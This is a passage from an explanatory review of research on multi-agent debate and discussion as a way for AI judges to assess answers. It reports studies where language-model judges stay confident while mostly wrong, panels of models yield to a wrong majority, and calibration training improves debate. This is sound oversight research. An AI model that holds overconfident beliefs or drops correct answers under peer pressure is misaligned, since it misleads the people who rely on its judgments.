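In another version, the system prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a general belief about each topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. With true beliefs, it chose the right statement 91.4% of the time before the debate, with an average confidence of 86.6. With false beliefs, it was right only 13.1% of the time, but its average confidence was still 82.8. After a debate, these fell to 8.1% and 79.9. There was almost no sign in the confidence ratings that most of the answers were wrong, though Claude was playing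 a part and might have given different ratings otherwise.

### Overconfidence without an opponent

Some participants discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer, without having to defend a side or beat anyone. Their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Questioning a consultant similarly raised confidence without improving accuracy.

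Discussion among models can also move judges toward the majority's answer even when it is wrong. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and gave some of them true general beliefs and others false ones. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panels combined several models with different personas, the pattern reversed, and judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. These panels varied both the models and the personas, so either change could be responsible.

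Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied confidence in a cooperative panel more closely. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, playing a skeptic, an advocate and an expert in the field, judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. They first answered separately, then read each other's reasoning and answered again, and a fixed rule combined their verdicts. The roles encouraged different judgments, but no agent gained anything by defeating another.

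The agents' confidence in the second round correlated strongly with their confidence in the first (0.69), but only weakly with whether they were right (0.10). Answers with a confidence between 0.9 and 1 were correct about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. The AUROC of their confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second, so confidence became slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but was still poor at it.

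The agents' confidence was nearly useless in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's reasoning, so neither rivalry nor discussion can have caused this. The slight improvement afterwards might have come from the discussion or from a second attempt. Ji also compared the panel's accuracy with a single judge's on six sets of questions, and the results were mixed. But the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

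The second round usually added little to the first. All three agents had the same evidence and the same underlying model. The advocate and the expert tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, use a simple model of belief to explain why such discussions often fail to improve accuracy. Suppose an agent keeps a count for each answer and starts with 3 for the right one and 2 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then hears an answer from a similar agent and adds 1 to that answer's count. With a probability of 0.6, it hears the right answer and its belief rises to 4 out of 6, or 67%. With a probability of 0.4, it hears the wrong one and its belief falls to 3 out of 6, or 50%. The average is

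0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.60

which is where it started. Individual agents change their minds, but the expected chance of a right answer stays the same.

Good information about confidence can break this deadlock. If right answers come with more confidence and therefore add 2 to the count, while wrong ones still add 1, the average becomes

0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 ≈ 0.63

and it can keep rising as the agents hear more answers. If confidence has almost nothing to do with being right, as in Ji's panel, weighting answers by it brings little benefit.

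Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their agents to state better-calibrated confidence. The reward combined the correctness of the answer with the log score of the stated confidence. They also started discussions with a more varied set of answers. On six reasoning tests, these methods gave more accurate results than ordinary discussion or a simple majority vote. The training also taught the agents to use one another's confidence, so better calibration may account for only part of the gain.
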